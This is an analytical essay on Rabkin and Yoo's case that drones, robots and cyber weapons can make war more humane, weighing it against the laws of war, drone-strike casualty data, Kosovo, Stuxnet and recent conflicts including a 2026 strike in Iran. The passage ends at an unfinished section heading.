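# Jeremy Rabkin's argument that robots and cyber weapons can make war more humane

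## Jeremy Rabkin, his book with John Yoo, and the legal terms it uses

Jeremy Rabkin is an American political scientist who has written about international law for much of his career. His main work on military technology is *Striking Power* (2017), a book with John Yoo, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Rabkin and Yoo argue that drones, robots and cyber weapons let a state put pressure on an opponent with less killing than older ways of fighting, and that the laws of war should change to accommodate them.

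Rabkin graduated from Cornell in 1974 and earned a doctorate in political science at Harvard. He taught in Cornell's Department of Government from 1980 until the spring of 2007, according to *Jeremy A. Rabkin*, a United States Institute of Peace biography from his years on its board. Congress founded the institute in 1984 to promote the peaceful settlement of conflicts. President George W. Bush appointed Rabkin to the board in 2007, and President Barack Obama gave him a second term, according to George Mason University's *Jeremy A. Rabkin*. In June 2007 he moved to George Mason's law school in Arlington, Virginia, where he taught international law, the law of armed conflict and constitutional history. The school's current profile, Antonin Scalia Law School's *Jeremy Rabkin*, lists him as professor emeritus and includes the Institute of Peace among his former posts. His earlier books include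 *Law Without Nations?* (2005), on national sovereignty.

Yoo worked on national security in the Justice Department under Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He drafted the legal memoranda that approved waterboarding and other harsh methods for interrogating terrorism suspects, which made him a contentious co-author for a book about loosening the laws of war.

### The plan and thesis of the book

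*Striking Power* opens with a political problem facing the new Trump administration, which wanted a more forceful foreign policy but shared its predecessor's reluctance to risk American lives. Rabkin and Yoo propose technology as the solution.

In chapters 1 and 2, Rabkin and Yoo argue from history that limited, coercive force is returning. The United States and its allies mobilised 600,000 troops to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but took Baghdad in 2003 with a little over a third as many. In Libya, they used air power and no ground troops to help rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Rabkin and Yoo concede that most of these interventions brought no permanent peace, since air attacks cannot control territory.

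Chapters 3 and 4 cover the history of the law of war. The title of chapter 3 borrows from an 1863 letter in which Abraham Lincoln wrote that civilised belligerents do all they can to hurt the enemy, "except a few things regarded as barbarous or cruel". Rabkin and Yoo admire roughly that standard. Chapter 4, "How the Law of War Was Hijacked", discusses the rules that diplomats negotiated in the 1970s. Chapters 5, 6 and 7 apply the book's argument to robots, cyber weapons (software that disrupts or damages an opponent's computers and whatever they control) and space.

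Rabkin and Yoo start from the idea that the goal of war is coercion, meaning the use or threat of limited harm to change an opponent's decision, rather than the destruction of its forces. Western governments that are reluctant to send troops now rely on economic sanctions, which punish entire populations and give the target time to adapt. Rabkin and Yoo think that drones and cyber attacks could hurt a target state's economy more quickly and selectively. Governments could use them in response to a nuclear programme, a terrorist group, a regional aggressor or a massacre when a large military response would be excessive and words would not be enough. In their view, rules that states wrote for mass armies should give way to allow this. They acknowledge that if force becomes cheaper and works better, "nations may turn to force more often to promote desirable ends". They expect each use of force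 to do less harm but also expect more uses, so the humanitarian case depends on the first effect outweighing the second.

The last chapter covers space weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and it bars military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit, missiles fired from the ground at satellites, or the jamming or blinding of satellites. Rabkin and Yoo want to use that freedom. Satellites already help armed forces find targets, and weapons in orbit might one day defend against nuclear missiles. They also claim that fighting in space endangers almost no civilians, because almost nobody is there. This is true of the blast, but people on the ground depend on satellites for navigation and communications, and wreckage stays in orbit.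 When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter from the debris.

### The legal terms

Two separate bodies of law apply to war. The law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, determines whether a state may use force at all. Its main rules are now in the United Nations Charter, which forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. The law of armed conflict, or *jus in bello*, governs how the fighting is done. It is also called the laws of war or international humanitarian law, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. If one country invades another without any legal excuse, the invasion breaks the law on resort to force, but an invading gunner who fires only at enemy tanks does not break the law of armed conflict, while a defending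 soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a war crime.

The rules on going to war and the rules on conduct in war can still affect each other in practice. According to Just Security's *Fighting an Illegal War and Fighting a War Illegally*, experts almost unanimously judged the recent American use of force in Venezuela, and the American and Israeli use of force in Iran, to be violations of international law. That judgment concerns the decision to attack and leaves open whether any particular strike was lawful. The essay also argues that a war to replace an enemy's whole system of government tempts the attacker to break the rules on conduct as well. Rabkin and Yoo want to rethink both bodies of law, but an argument for changing one may not support changing the other. For example, a weapon that spares civilians might make the conduct of a strike more lawful without giving the attacking state any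 right to be at war.

In the law of armed conflict, the rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. An air force may bomb a barracks, for example, but not the block of flats across the road to frighten the soldiers' families. Rabkin and Yoo mainly want to relax the rule's protection of civilian property. They write that, with precise weapons, the law "need not fuss over the line between targetable military and immune civilian assets".

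Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a single enemy lookout stands on the roof of a crowded hospital, he is a lawful target, but bringing down the building to kill him would break the rule, while shooting him with a rifle would not. The rule does not require the two sides to suffer similar losses, although people often use "proportionality" that way in everyday speech. Whether a commander has broken the rule depends on what he could reasonably expect beforehand, so a commander who had good reason to believe a house was empty does not break it if a family turns out to have been inside.

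A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary international law binds states, with or without a treaty, because states generally follow a practice and regard it as law. For example, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on targeting, prohibits reprisals against civilians. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy obey the rules again. The prohibition binds every state that joined the protocol without a reservation on the point. The United States never ratified it, so the prohibition binds the United States only if it has also become custom, which the American government disputes. Rabkin and Yoo expect that states, as they use more precise force, "can change the rules developed in the era of mass armies". Custom would let them do so without a new treaty, but only if many states went along. If other states protest one state's new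 practice, it may count as a violation.

The remaining two terms are "remotely piloted drone" and "autonomous weapon". A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose weapons are fired by a human at a distance. The crew of an American Reaper, for instance, watch a video feed from a ground station, choose the target and release the missile. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. An early example is Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. Rabkin and Yoo use "robots" loosely for both. They write, for example, that Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump "ordered robots to kill individuals", although human crews fired the missiles in those strikes. The record of drone strikes may therefore be useful for judging precise munitions and long surveillance,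 but it is poor evidence of how well a machine would choose its own targets.

### Talks and interviews

Rabkin and Yoo launched the book at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and discussed it on the institute's podcast, which Ricochet carries. Rabkin also appeared on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, a programme for lawyers who work on computer security. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, hosted the interview with Brian Egan, who had been the State Department's legal adviser under Obama. Baker (2017) introduced Rabkin as co-author of a book that deflates "75 years of inflated claims about the law of war" as a prelude to asking how to use the new weapons. Baker was sympathetic, and had already complained in *Foreign Policy* that lawyers were crippling America's defence against cyberwar. Rabkin had cited that article in earlier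 work on cyber conflict.

Vitkowsky (2017), in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, gave the book a favourable review for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. But he warned that it was likely to "irritate, if not infuriate" practitioners and scholars of the law of armed conflict.

The Federalist Society also published a long transcript of Rabkin speaking at its *Third Annual Mike Lewis Memorial Teleforum* (2018). The other speaker, Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University, had helped prepare the Tallinn Manual, a study by scholars working through a NATO centre in Estonia of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Rabkin objected that the manual took Additional Protocol I as its baseline, although the United States is not a party. He said it therefore left in doubt the American position that a state may enforce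 the rules by threatening to retaliate in kind, which he thought the United States might well want to do in cyberspace. He also objected that the manual made no provision for humanitarian intervention. He called it shameful that the United States had not tried to shut down Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts urged on the killers in the 1994 genocide, and he wanted Washington to reserve the right to stop such a broadcaster by cyber means.

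The Rwandan case is one of the most appealing examples of bloodless force. It supports the book's proposals on targeting less well, because the main legal obstacle to jamming a foreign radio station in peacetime is the set of rules on intervening in another state's territory at all.

Rabkin also urged the American government to announce a few red lines. He agreed with a ranking he had heard from specialists, in which states tolerate spying and false information, even a temporary shutdown of services is only a kind of vandalism, but changing the numbers inside the banking system could be devastating. He said the United States should treat such changes as a "direct threat to our vital interest", and he spoke of a ferocious response to the gravest attacks. He also put tampering with vote counts at the top of the list, but not Russia's online campaigning during the 2016 election, which he placed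 "in the misdemeanor category" if it was illegal at all.

These remarks are in tension with the book, in which Rabkin and Yoo present disrupting a rival's financial networks as a way to coerce it with far less bloodshed. If Americans would respond ferociously to an attack on their banks, the rival might do the same, and the lives saved by the first move could be lost in the retaliation. Rabkin's line between interrupting a service and corrupting its data partly addresses this problem, but it works only if the other side draws the same line and can tell during the attack which of the two is happening.

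Rabkin has continued to work on the subject in retirement. He moderated the Federalist Society's *2025 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum*, on Russian attacks on civilians and energy infrastructure in Ukraine. In 2026 he moderated a discussion of American operations in Venezuela and Ecuador at which Yoo spoke. According to JNS's *The rules of war are not what you think*, he argued in a 2025 interview with Aylana Meisel of the Israel Law & Liberty Forum that the moral legitimacy of a war must shape how the legal rules apply, above all in wars of survival. He counted Israel's war against Hamas and Ukraine's resistance to Russia as such wars. He and Meisel both disputed the separation between the law on resort to force and the law of armed conflict.

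This claim goes further than the one about new weapons, because it would loosen the rules for an army with a just cause even if its weapons were no more precise than old artillery. It fits an older complaint by the political theorist Peter Berkowitz, whose book on Israel and the laws of war Rabkin had reviewed. In *Friendly Fire*, published in Jewish Review of Books, Berkowitz wrote that he wanted to reform the modern laws of war and that Rabkin was "keen to overthrow them". Defenders of the separation have a practical reason for it. If a just cause earned an army looser rules, both armies in Ukraine would claim them, because Russia also says that its cause is just.

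## How precise weapons are supposed to make war smaller

Rabkin and Yoo's case that new weapons will make war smaller rests on four linked claims. First, a precise strike does less harm than the bombing it replaces. Second, drones are cheap and carry no crew, so governments can carry out limited strikes that they would otherwise avoid. Third, a limited strike hurts the opponent and shows that the attacker is willing to do more. Fourth, the opponent then settles before a full war starts. The later claims could be false even if the early ones are true, because a strike that spares bystanders may still fail to persuade the opponent to settle.

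Drones make strikes more precise by giving their crews more time. A crew can watch a suspect for weeks, wait until he is away from other people, and hold fire if civilians appear. With no pilot aboard, a drone can also fly lower. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect the pilots from Serbian air defences, which made its strikes less accurate. The missile itself accounts for little of the gain in precision. Rabkin and Yoo point out that Predator and Reaper drones fire the same missiles as crewed aircraft and should be about as accurate. In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, an essay adapted from the book, Rabkin and Yoo (2017) write that the US Air Force can buy twenty Predators for the price of one F-35 fighter.

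### Why a small strike might prevent a large war

Rabkin and Yoo link small strikes to fewer wars by drawing on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied conflict as a form of bargaining. Even enemies usually want to avoid the losses of a war, so they have reason to make a deal that reflects who would probably win it. Rabkin and Yoo compare such enemies to the parties in a lawsuit, who do better to settle than to pay for a trial whose result both can predict. They offer this as one possible theory in support of their intuition.

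In their version, the value of a war to a state is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 15. A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 is at least as good as war for both. But if B wrongly puts A's chance of winning at 20 per cent, B expects 80 − 15 = 65 from a war and will give up no more than 35. A will not accept less than 45, so they fight.

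Such mistakes are easy to make, because states hide some of their strengths and bluff about others. Rabkin and Yoo's example is Saddam Hussein, who seems to have assumed in 1990 that nobody would seriously oppose his seizure of Kuwait. A diplomatic protest may not correct an error like that, since a state that is bluffing can protest too. A limited attack is harder to fake because it uses up resources, reveals what the attacker can do, and will hurt the leader who ordered it politically at home if he backs down. Drones and cyber weapons would give governments more steps between a protest and an invasion, each with another chance for both sides to stop. Rabkin and Yoo also think that a small strike could punish a state for breaking an agreement without ending the agreement.

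Economic sanctions already give governments an option between protest and invasion, but they hurt whole populations. Under the sanctions of the early 1990s, Rabkin and Yoo write, unemployment and extreme poverty affected half of Serbia's population, and average income fell by half. Disabling one facility for a week might put more pressure on a government and hurt fewer people. But this is an advantage only if the strike replaces the sanctions, and the United States used both sanctions and sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme.

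### The drone record in Pakistan

The American drone campaign in Pakistan offers the longest record of precise strikes outside a conventional war. Rabkin and Yoo put the number of strikes between 2004 and 2015 at 389, only 11 of them before January 2008. They put the deaths from 2006 to 2015 at 2,789 militants, from the Taliban, al-Qaeda and allied groups, and 158 civilians, which makes civilians about 5 per cent of the dead. On these figures the average strike killed between seven and eight people, so many strikes hit groups rather than a single wanted man.

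Rabkin and Yoo credit the numbers only to "some estimates". They match the tally kept by *The Long War Journal*, a website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. That tally relied mainly on press reports. Other organisations used similar material and counted more civilian deaths. New America, another Washington think tank, counted between 245 and 303 in Pakistan, or 8 to 10 per cent of its total. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, whose count runs to 2018, counted between 424 and 969, or roughly 17 to 24 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how each organisation decided who was a militant, which reporters could seldom check themselves in the tribal areas.

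In the book, Rabkin and Yoo also cite outside estimates that American drones killed over 3,000 suspected militants and more than 1,000 civilians across the Middle East and East Africa. By those estimates, civilians were about a quarter of the dead, which is near the top of a wide range that has the 5 per cent figure at its low end.

Even a quarter may look good beside the thousands of bombs that Rabkin and Yoo say air forces would have dropped to destroy similar targets in the Second World War or Vietnam. But the United States would not have bombed Pakistani towns that way in 2010. The realistic alternatives were a commando raid, a crewed aircraft with the same missile, an offensive by the Pakistani army, or no attack. Drones may well have been less deadly than an army offensive. Where the alternative was no attack, every civilian death was an additional one, and the case for the strike depends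 on what the militants it killed would otherwise have done.

### Whether cheap force means more force

Critics of drones have worried more about the number of strikes than about any single strike. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected in 2010 that drones "make it easier to kill without risk to a State's forces". Christof Heyns, who later held the same post, feared long, low-intensity campaigns with few limits on where or when force was used, which would leave societies no time to recover. P. W. Singer, a specialist on military robots at the Brookings Institution, predicted that as uncrewed systems spread, "we'll become more likely to use force".

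Rabkin and Yoo largely accept the prediction but dispute that it is bad news. States, they write, "will use force too little, not too much". They argue that a state that stops a genocide or a nuclear programme pays the whole cost while every other state shares the benefit, so each has an incentive to leave the job to someone else. Cheaper weapons, in their view, make it more likely that some state will act. A later essay from the Hoover Institution, written after the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had begun, maintains this view and describes the defenders of international order as "too hesitant". But it makes smaller claims for the technology. It acknowledges that trenches, massed artillery and attrition have persisted in Ukraine, and calls the benefits of the new weapons evolutionary.

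Rabkin and Yoo intend states to use force more often. They want states to act against terrorist plots long before the plots mature, and to use gentler weapons the less certain the threat is. This is sensible up to a point, but evidence is weaker early on, so a state that strikes early will hit more people whose plots would have come to nothing, or who had no plot.

Whether the total harm falls depends on how much more often states strike. Suppose a state would have carried out 10 conventional air raids that killed 50 people each, for a total of 500 deaths. If it instead carries out 60 precise strikes that kill 10 people each, the total is 600, or 20 per cent more. The total would be the same with 50 precise strikes, five times the number of conventional raids.

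The United States carried out 11 drone strikes in Pakistan in the four years from 2004 to 2007, then 35 in 2008 and 117 in 2010. The number had fallen to 24 by 2014, so the use of force does not have to keep growing just because force is easy to use. The weapon alone cannot explain the rise either, since the United States had armed drones throughout. Rabkin and Yoo could add that counting strikes leaves out the wars and massacres that strikes prevent. They put the dead of the Rwandan genocide at nearly a million, and preventing even one such massacre would outweigh a great many drone strikes. The humanitarian case therefore needs evidence that limited strikes prevent larger disasters.

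The bargaining model also partly supports the critics. In the example above, the possible deals range from 45 to 75, a width equal to the two sides' combined costs of war. If new weapons cut each side's cost from 15 to 5, the range would shrink to between 55 and 65. War would then follow if B underestimated A's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, instead of more than 30. Rabkin and Yoo can answer that drones lower the cost of a limited strike, while a full war between great powers remains terrible. That answer works well for the United States and China, but it is less convincing when a strong state attacks a weak opponent that can hardly hit back, as in most American drone strikes.

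### Whether a cheap strike shows resolve

"The more costly the signal, the more credible the information becomes," Rabkin and Yoo write. They also recommend drones for being cheap and putting no pilot in danger. But those advantages make it hard for a strike to send a credible signal, because the target learns little about what the attacker would sacrifice to win. The target may even conclude that the attacker chose drones because it will not accept casualties, and decide to hold out.

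Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) that not risking pilots can itself be an advantage, because a state that loses none can keep up a campaign for longer than its opponent can hope to endure. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they considered costly signals less credible than signaling theory assumes. The survey is a useful check on an assumption that scholars had mostly made without data, but it records officers' beliefs about threats and doesn't show that governments gave in to them. Zegart also has in mind future drones that can survive in defended airspace, which the slow Predator and Reaper cannot do for long.

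Most of Rabkin and Yoo's historical examples involve more dangerous methods than drone strikes. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade instead of bombing the Soviet missile sites, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. The blockade was limited, but it put American crews in the path of Soviet ships while American nuclear forces were on high alert. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Rabkin and Yoo also say that the American bombing of Libya in 1986 forced Muammar Gaddafi to reduce his support for terrorism. Two years later, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of their murder.

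The same difficulty affects the suggestion that robots could replace "tripwire" troops. A tripwire force is a small unit that a state stations on an ally's territory. It is too weak to stop an invasion, but an invader would have to kill its soldiers. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Berlin. It could do little against the Soviet army, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out. If robots served as the tripwire, an invader could get past them without killing anyone, and governments would have time to negotiate before the public demanded revenge.

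Something like this happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike at the last moment, saying it would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a crew left room to avoid a war, as Rabkin and Yoo would expect. But it also allowed Iran to destroy the aircraft without being bombed for it, and a tripwire is supposed to make an attacker expect retaliation.

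Human tripwires may not work very well either. Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex, describes a book by his colleague Dan Reiter that compares Schelling's ideas with the historical record and finds that they often fail. Reiter found essentially no case in which brinkmanship, deliberately creating a risk that events will get out of hand, led to successful coercion. If he is right, a state would give up less by replacing its tripwire troops with robots than Schelling's theory implies, but the theory would also be a poor foundation for the rest of the argument. In *Contra Schelling*, Womack also argues that dominant powers now find coercion less effective, because more states can act for themselves and the issues between them are more entangled than in the Cold War.

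Another problem with cyber operations is that the attacker usually hides. Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Rabkin and Yoo think it may have delayed the nuclear programme by a few years without injuring anyone, and that uncertainty about its source helped both sides avoid escalation. They also suggest that it improved America's position in later negotiations. Secrecy is fine for sabotage, but for some time the Iranians did not know why their centrifuges were breaking, and an attack they did not know about could not have shown them American resolve.

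Rabkin and Yoo acknowledged in 2017 that no government had admitted to using a cyber attack to make another change its policy. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in twenty produced a concession. Many of these operations were spying or harassment in which the attacker may not have demanded anything, so the figure probably understates what a state determined to coerce another could achieve. Still, it gives little reason to expect cyber attacks to settle disputes regularly.

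### Accurate weapons in Ukraine and Iran

Vitkowsky, whose review was otherwise favourable, complained that Rabkin and Yoo treat control over a weapon as if it were control over the political result. A strike that one government intends as a restrained signal may look to the other like the start of a war. He added that a militarily weaker but technically capable opponent could acquire the same weapons, which might make a crisis less stable.

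Rabkin and Yoo also expect that states at war will spare civilians as far as their weapons allow, since killing them hardens the enemy and ruins what the attacker hopes to gain. The war in Ukraine counts against this prediction. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, most of them in Ukrainian-controlled territory. Many of these drones have the kind of precision that Rabkin and Yoo welcome. A camera shows the operator the target until the moment of impact, so bad aim cannot explain most of the deaths. A separate United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russia's deliberate drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region were crimes against humanity.

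An accurate weapon can still hit the wrong target. During the American and Israeli war against Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. A more accurate missile would not have prevented these deaths if the intelligence was out of date.

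AI certainly played a part in the wider campaign. Newsweek reported that Maven, the American company Palantir's targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven's role in the Minab strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

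Whatever the investigation finds, the pace of the campaign matters for Rabkin and Yoo's argument. They say drones can watch one man for weeks. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Even if officers prepared much of the list in advance, they would have had little time to recheck each target.

### Ground troops and democratic control

In the review essay *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, Perez (2019), a law professor at the Catholic University of America, calls the book's case powerful but thinks it rests on debatable assumptions. One is that the United States can manage with smaller ground forces. Perez cites Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, who argues that the country still needs large army and marine units to deter other powers and help stabilise places torn by civil war or terrorism. Perez calls the alternative "grand strategy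 on the cheap" because it deals with the worst symptoms and leaves the causes in place. He contrasts it with the American troops who stayed in Germany, Japan and South Korea for generations after the fighting stopped.

A drone can kill a militia commander, but it cannot police the town he controlled. This is a serious objection to relying on drones for humanitarian intervention, where the killing may resume once the aircraft leave. The objection matters less if the aim is to destroy a weapons plant or punish a particular act.

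Perez worries more about government at home. Ancient Athens depended on a fleet rowed by free citizens, so it needed the support of the men it sent to fight. Perez asks whether a state that no longer needs many citizens as soldiers will still care what they think as voters. He notes that Congress already does little to control the president's use of force, and he fears that robots will shift power further towards the few people and companies that command the technology. He admits that this is a Cassandra's tale. The move away from mass citizen armies is older than armed drones, since the United States ended conscription in 1973.

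But the worry bears directly on Rabkin and Yoo's own theory. They say a limited attack is credible partly because a leader who starts one and then backs down will suffer politically. Voters can punish a retreat only if they were following the fight, and they are less likely to follow it when no American soldiers are involved.

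## Attacking civilian infrastructure and computer networks: the proposed change in the law

Rabkin and Yoo want to widen the list of things a state may attack. According to Vitkowsky, probably the book's most radical legal claim is that a state should prefer an attack on civilian infrastructure to one on a military facility if the first needs less force and carries "less chance of serious death and destruction". For example, if a government could stop an enemy's offensive either by bombing a base and killing 200 soldiers, or by shutting down for a week the computers that clear payments between the enemy's banks, Rabkin and Yoo would have it shut down the computers.

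Rabkin and Yoo would permit attacks on civilian property but not on civilians. In a second review, the Federalist Society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, Vitkowsky describes the permission as limited to non-lethal force. It is still very broad, because it drops the need for any military connection. Existing law protects every civilian object unless it is also a military objective. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A power station that runs an army's radar can meet this test, but one that only heats flats cannot, however few people its loss would harm.

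They would also change the proportionality rule. According to the Federalist Society review, they would ask only whether the harm to civilians significantly outweighs the benefits of a faster, less destructive end to the war. The present rule counts only a concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a commander expects a blackout to kill 100 people indirectly and to slow the enemy's repair shops a little. Under the present rule, those deaths would almost certainly be excessive. But if he believes the blackout has a one-in-ten chance of ending a war that would otherwise kill 5,000 more people, the new test lets him count 500 expected lives saved. Nobody can check that probability, and he has an incentive to overestimate it.

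### Kosovo, 1999

In the Kosovo war, NATO bombed power stations, bridges and broadcasting towers in Serbia. Its first attacks on the power supply were close to what Rabkin and Yoo have in mind. On the night of 2 May 1999, American aircraft scattered carbon filaments over electrical switchyards, which short-circuited the lines and cut power to about 70 per cent of the country. Engineers restored most of it within a day or so. Later that month NATO used explosives instead, which did lasting damage.

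NATO's lawyers justified these targets under the two-part test. Electricity ran air defences and command posts, bridges carried troops and supplies, and the broadcasting network also relayed military communications. But Jamie Shea, NATO's spokesman, said in late May that President Slobodan Milošević could restore his people's water and electricity by accepting NATO's conditions. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told reporters he hoped that Serbs without power or bridges would turn against their president. Rabkin and Yoo, as Vitkowsky quotes them, think that "military lawyers have turned somersaults to justify these attacks". They think governments should admit to "employing force against civilian targets to pressure their enemies".

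This candour has some appeal, since the radar on the same circuit was clearly not the only reason for turning off the lights in Belgrade. But the legal reason did restrict NATO's choice of targets, because a bakery or a school does not power military radar. Rabkin and Yoo's own test, which would permit non-lethal attacks on property, would easily cover the carbon filaments but not everything else NATO did. It would not cover the bombing of Serbian state television's headquarters in the middle of the night on 23 April, which killed 16 employees. A committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reported in 2000 that the strike was defensible as an attack on a military communications network, but doubtful if the only aim was to stop propaganda. It recommended no investigation.

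### The case against Additional Protocol I

Rabkin and Yoo think the law of war should develop from what states do, through flexible standards applied afterwards. They borrow the contrast between rules and standards from ordinary law. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who had been even slightly careless could recover no damages. A standard such as reasonableness lets a judge weigh all the circumstances. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they produce bad results in cases their makers did not foresee, and new weapons create many such cases. Rabkin and Yoo would therefore let states use the weapons first and settle the law once they know what the weapons do.

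Additional Protocol I did the opposite. Diplomats negotiated it between 1974 and 1977, before desktop computers, the internet or satellite navigation. Rabkin and Yoo complain that it fixed in law the assumptions of that decade, when the Cold War and decolonisation dominated world politics.

Rabkin (2014), in *Anglo-American Dissent From the European Law of War*, also argues that the protocol's "Basic Rule", which requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives, had no counterpart in any earlier treaty. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade the bombardment of undefended towns and required attackers to spare hospitals and churches as far as possible, which implied much weaker protection for an ordinary building in a defended town. In the nineteenth century, British and American jurists defended the seizure of private cargo at sea as more humane than great battles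 on land. Rabkin objects morally that the protocol puts civilians and "civilian objects" under one prohibition, which obscures the difference between killing people and damaging their property. He also asks why a state may wreck an economy through sanctions but not through force. Under Western sanctions, Iran's oil revenues fell by half between 2011 and 2012, and there were food riots in several cities.

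The British and American record does not separate life from property as neatly as the theory does. Rabkin himself places the food blockade of Germany in the First World War and the bombing of cities in the same tradition, and both killed very large numbers of civilians. Rabkin and Yoo prefer standards, like the one judges apply in negligence cases, but they also stress that no central institution applies international law throughout the world. Without one, a standard of reasonableness mostly leaves each army to judge itself. The protocol is also less rigid than they suggest, since its ban on "excessive" civilian harm is the kind of standard they favour.

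### Whether the protocol binds the United States anyway

President Ronald Reagan declined to submit the protocol to the Senate in 1987, calling it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". Rabkin and Yoo object that courts and scholars have since bound the United States to much of it by calling it customary law. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, for example, the International Court of Justice treated the main humanitarian treaties as a guide to the conduct expected of all states. Rabkin and Yoo argue that this approach turns promises into custom and ignores contrary practice. Rabkin makes the same complaint about the large study of customary law that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2005. He says that Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote it, compiled what states had said rather than what they had done.

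The ICRC replies that official statements, military manuals and criminal laws are also things that states do. A manual sets out what a state may punish its own soldiers for. Breaking a rule does not cancel it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within it. By this reasoning, the Kosovo example counts against Rabkin and Yoo. NATO's lawyers argued that the property was not purely civilian rather than claiming a right to bomb civilian property, which is evidence that NATO governments thought the rule bound them.

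Reagan's refusal is also weaker evidence than it seems. His chief complaint was that the protocol gave guerrillas the status of lawful combatants, and the United States conceded at the time that much of the protocol restated accepted practice. In 1999 it ratified a treaty on landmines that uses the protocol's definition of a military objective and forbids aiming mines at civilian objects.

The American government's disagreement is over how broad the definition is. The US Navy's handbook allows attacks on economic targets that "indirectly but effectively" sustain the enemy's ability to fight. Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch scholar of the law of war, objected that this could cover virtually every activity in an enemy country. Rabkin's argument about reprisals is stronger. Britain joined the protocol in 1998 but reserved a right to retaliate in kind, and its 2004 military manual rejects an international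 tribunal's finding that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians.

### Stuxnet and disruption without bloodshed

Cyber weapons suit the proposal because an attacker can adjust the harm and often undo it. A website flooded with traffic comes back when the traffic stops, whereas bombing an exchange does lasting damage. This is useful for coercion because the attacker can offer to stop and let the victim's economy recover if the victim gives in.

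Rabkin and Yoo's main example is Stuxnet, a virus that reached the controllers of Iran's centrifuges. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Rabkin and Yoo cite it to argue that a state should be free to act against a weapons programme before an attack is imminent. Stuxnet illustrates force without bloodshed, but it is a poor example of reversible force because Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges.

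Stuxnet also spread to computers in many other countries but did little harm there, because its destructive code ran only when it found a particular arrangement of equipment. Other attackers have been less careful. The Federalist Society review mentions NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. NotPetya crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, among many others, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

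Rabkin and Yoo dismiss warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would devastate a country through its computers. "Fervid imagination seems to have outrun physical possibility," they write, pointing out that Stuxnet reportedly took four or five years and billions of dollars to develop. Their scepticism has held up so far, since no cyber attack has killed people on the scale of Pearl Harbor. But if a precise attack takes years to prepare, a government cannot count on having one ready in a crisis, which weakens their own proposal. The cost may have fallen since Stuxnet, which would make the coercive attacks they recommend easier to carry out, but also a cyber Pearl Harbor.

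### The Tallinn Manual and what governments have said since

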